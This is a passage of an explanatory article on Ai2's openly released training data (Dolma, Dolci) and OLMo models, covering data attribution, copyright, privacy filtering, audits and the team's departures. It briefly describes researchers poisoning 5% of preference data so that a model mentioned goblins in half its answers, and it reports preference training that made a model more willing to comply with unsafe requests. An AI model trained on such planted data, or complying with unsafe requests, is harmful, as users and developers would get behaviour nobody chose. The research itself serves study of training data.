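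They also found examples in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. The model scored worse on safety after preference training. Ai2 describes the same decline in Olmo, along with a stranger change that Goodfire's method found and that developers would be unlikely to test for. The model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

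For many of these experiments, Bhalla and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci. They needed the preference data, down to the individual responses, but not the model's pretraining data, which Meta withholds. Having the preference data also let them change it. In one experiment, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in half of its answers on one set of tests.

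Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* applies the same approach to a harmful behavior that nobody had planted. The behavior arose during OLMo 2's preference training, and the researchers could see it by comparing checkpoints from before and after that stage. They ranked the training examples by their estimated contribution to the behavior, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected labels. They repeated the preference training from the same starting checkpoint and compared the results with a run on the original data. This was feasible because preference training is short. The same experiment on a pretraining corpus would have required pretraining the model again each time.

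## What does releasing the data cost, and what does it leave unsolved?

A developer that promises to publish its training data can't buy text from owners who forbid republishing it. In the Interconnects interview, Soldaini said that people were offering to sell datasets to Ai2 all the time, but balked as soon as Ai2 asked whether it could release them. A closed lab can sign those deals. Lambert asked whether the team could make more progress on data at a lab that kept its data private. Lo agreed at once and called the work of being open "such a time sink".

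Publishing also takes labor. Groeneveld wanted to release OLMo's failed training runs, but someone would have had to convert the checkpoints and explain what each run was for. Soldaini thought opening Ai2's storage to the public without such explanations would be "utterly useless". The team had learned this from a version of OLMo released in July 2024 without a blog post or much documentation. Researchers found it hard to work with, and Lo said the team usually sent them back to the April version.

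Groeneveld replied that outsiders' work can make the effort worthwhile. Microsoft and Apple promote their own programming languages, he said, but the open-source community chose Python, and Python won. He hoped that a university group would try an idea on small models with OLMo's code, and that Ai2 would then test it on larger ones. Nobody in the interview put a figure on the costs or the benefits. The missing datasets are a harder problem, because outside help can't give Ai2 the right to publish them.

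### Copyright

Dolma still contains copyrighted text, even though it leaves out Books3. Soldaini and colleagues chose several sources partly for their licenses, including open-access papers and permissively licensed code, but they acknowledge that the web crawls may contain copyrighted material and say that no current tool can reliably find it at this scale. They defend the release partly by arguing that all the sources were publicly available and that other developers were already training on them. That argument is unlikely to persuade a writer who objects to those developers. Copyright law also treats training on a text and distributing copies of it as separate acts, and Ai2 does both. A court could rule that training is fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed copying, without deciding whether anyone may distribute the corpus.

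US courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted text is legal either. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defense for training a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but it distinguished that tool from generative AI. Two California judges had found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one of them said such copying would often be illegal. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026.

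Lawsuits may also have made companies more secretive. According to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, lawsuits have barely changed where developers get their data but have drastically reduced what they disclose. EleutherAI compares models from 2020 to 2022 with later ones, and reports that researchers at some companies said lawsuits kept them from publishing work on data. That testimony makes the claim credible, but lawsuits were not the only cause. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld such details from its GPT-4 report in March 2023. Openness also carries a legal risk, because an author can search Dolma for a book and take the result to a lawyer.

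One answer is to use only text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. EleutherAI, Ai2 and other groups spent two years collecting eight terabytes of it for the Common Pile, and Soldaini co-wrote the paper on the collection. It includes almost 300,000 public-domain books. Much of the work was establishing the license for each item. EleutherAI trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the corpus, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion, and found them comparable to leading models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text.

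In tests with smaller models, the Common Pile did about as well as the original Pile but worse than FineWeb, a large corpus of filtered web pages. EleutherAI says FineWeb did better because its makers started with far more text and so could discard more of it.

A corpus like this reduces legal risk but differs more from what closed developers use. The Dolma team made the same point about data trusts and licensing schemes, which would let people consent to the use of their text. No leading model had been trained on such data, so relying on it would have made Dolma less representative.

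### Privacy and the license

To protect people's privacy, Dolma's toolkit uses fixed character patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If a web page contains five or fewer, it replaces each one with a marker. It drops pages with six or more, on the theory that they probably reveal other personal details too. Soldaini and colleagues rejected machine-learning detectors because they would have been too slow. In data ablations, which compare models trained on different versions of the data, the choice between replacing these details and dropping the pages made no difference to the model's scores.

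The main part of the paper reports that the filter masked details in only 0.02% of web documents and dropped 0.001%. The data sheet in the appendix gives 0.05% and 0.11%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The filter's pattern for phone numbers matches only the US format of three digits, three more and then four, so a London number written as 020 7946 0958 stays in. The filter also misses names, home addresses and medical histories, because they follow no such pattern.

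Masking also protects people less in an open corpus than in a private one. Dolma records the address of every web page, which helps researchers trace a model's output but also lets a reader go to the original page and find a phone number that Ai2 masked. The data sheet explains how to recover the original pages from Common Crawl.

People who want their personal data removed can ask Ai2 through an online form, but they first have to suspect that it is in the corpus. Ai2 can delete the text only from its own copy, which leaves other people's downloads and the models trained on them unchanged. The Dolma team did not ask the writers for consent and says that similar projects don't either. In Ai2's favor, a closed developer may well have the same pages, and outsiders cannot search its corpus to find out.

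At first Ai2 also relied on the license to prevent harm. The Decoder reported that researchers had to provide contact information and agree to Dolma's intended use before downloading it. In its summary of the ImpACT licenses, Ai2 counted models trained on the data as derivatives, so the restrictions also applied to those models. If someone broke the restrictions and did not correct the violation within 30 days, Ai2 could report it on its website.

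Ai2 replaced Dolma's old license with ODC-BY in April 2024 because it thought researchers' unexpected uses of the dataset called for a more flexible license. This removed a safeguard even though, as Ai2 conceded in the same announcement, its tools for removing personal information and hateful content were "not perfect". The loss may not have mattered much in practice, since the old license relied partly on users reporting honestly on their own projects.

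Dolma's data sheet still describes the old terms of release. Its answer on whether the dataset complies with European data protection law cites limits on access and a license that prohibits discriminatory uses. Under the new license, according to Ai2's page for the dataset, users must still follow the terms of the original sources, because a license for the collection cannot give away other people's rights in its contents.

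### What does a finding on OLMo show about a closed model?

Dolma has about 4.4 billion documents, so spending one second on each would take almost 140 years. Soldaini and colleagues concede that nobody can fully inspect a corpus this large, and that they therefore cannot fully describe its quality or the harm it might do. Search tools help answer specific questions, but someone has to think of those questions first.

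Even perfect knowledge of Dolma would give only indirect evidence about GPT or Claude, and its strength would depend on the finding. Results about a source that several developers use carry over fairly well. Soldaini and colleagues found over 90% of HumanEval, OpenAI's set of programming problems, in Dolma, and they report that public GitHub repositories often contain copies of test sets. Any developer that trained on public GitHub code probably collected many of the same problems, unless it filtered them out. The link between repetition and memorization should also hold for other models trained similarly.

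It is harder to say whether results about the mixture of sources carry over. In small experiments for the Dolma paper, the presence of a source mattered more than its exact share. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, a model trained without code scored zero, one trained with 5% code scored 8.8, and one trained with 15% scored 10.1. Two other models, trained on mixtures with 4.9% and 24.2% academic and reference text, fitted scientific papers almost equally well. If this holds for larger models, outsiders would still need to know which sources are in a closed model's corpus, but they could learn a lot about the model without knowing the proportions.

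Other findings may not transfer to closed models at all. Matlin and colleagues mapped which text helps with social reasoning, and the map changed with the corpus. For a closed model, their map is therefore a hypothesis that only the company can check.

An OLMo result can also show that a score has more than one possible explanation. OLMo 2 beat chance on false-belief questions that were absent from its training data, so a model can do that without memorizing the questions. A closed model with the same score may still have memorized them.

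### Can summaries or audits do the job instead?

Soldaini's argument is about science, but Ai2 now makes a broader claim. In November 2026 it wrote that outsiders' discoveries about its models, including gaps in their medical knowledge, show how openness moves AI toward "greater transparency and accountability". However, Ai2 had already published its data, and outsiders need another way to hold a company accountable when it publishes nothing.

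The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect for new models on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing it a year later, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's template, developers name the main public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most text, in general the top 10%, but they don't have to publish the text itself.

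Confidential inspection allows a closer look at the data, but by fewer people. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors suing it examine training data in a secured room at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet access. An independent auditor could work in a similar way.

A novelist who wants to know whether OpenAI trained on their book could learn from a European summary that the company had scraped a site where the book appears, but not whether the book itself was in the corpus. An inspector could search for the book and report back, if the agreement allowed it, but the novelist would have to trust the inspector and trust that the company had provided everything. With a public corpus, the novelist could run the search themselves, and so could anyone who doubted the result.

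A published corpus could leave out some of the data a model was trained on. Ai2 also releases checkpoints and the order of the data, so outsiders with enough computing power can check by resuming training from one checkpoint and seeing whether the model ends up close to the next.

Audits have an advantage for dangerous or private material. EleutherAI argues that if companies believe their models could help people make weapons, auditors should be able to confirm that the companies filtered text about weapon-making from the training data. Publishing everything the filters caught would defeat the purpose. Auditors can also examine text that a company has licensed but may not redistribute, which Ai2's approach of publishing the data can never cover. But auditors usually answer a fixed set of questions, while anyone can use a public corpus, and most studies of OLMo came from people with their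 own questions.

### Can open pretraining last?

In 2026 Ai2 lost much of the team that had built OLMo. GeekWire counted at least ten former Ai2 employees at Microsoft, among them Soldaini, Lo, Groeneveld and Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive. They joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, then led by Mustafa Suleyman. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft 2.5* that Farhadi was leading the team by August and described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency, with Microsoft building its own frontier models.

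When Ai2 announced Farhadi's departure in March, its board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with companies that spend billions was the best use of charitable funds. Ai2's main backer had also switched from providing an overall annual budget to funding individual proposals, which GeekWire's sources said played a role in the departures. Ai2 replied that its mission was unchanged and pointed to a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia support.

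Lambert also left Ai2. In *Farewell Ai2*, on Interconnects, he wrote that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and were falling further behind. He still expected Ai2's research culture to survive what he called the rebuild, and said many graduate students at a leading university had told him they were building on Olmo.

Soldaini's move does not show a change of view. GeekWire quotes none of the researchers who left, and people change jobs for many reasons. The case for open data does not depend on where Soldaini works, but someone has to pay to produce and release the data.

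Olmicro, which Ai2 released on November 30, is the best sign so far that the work is continuing. It comes with training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. According to Ai2's announcement, pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, and the largest about a week on sixteen such machines. A university group could therefore change the corpus and pretrain the smallest model again, the experiment that is too expensive with larger models.

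The results may not hold at larger sizes, however. Ai2 used the four smaller Olmicro models to predict the largest one's average benchmark score and came within 0.3 points, but an average can be predictable even when a particular behavior appears only in bigger models. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, while the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. Ai2 has pretrained and published small models since the departures, but it has not yet shown that it can work at the scale of Olmo 3 again.
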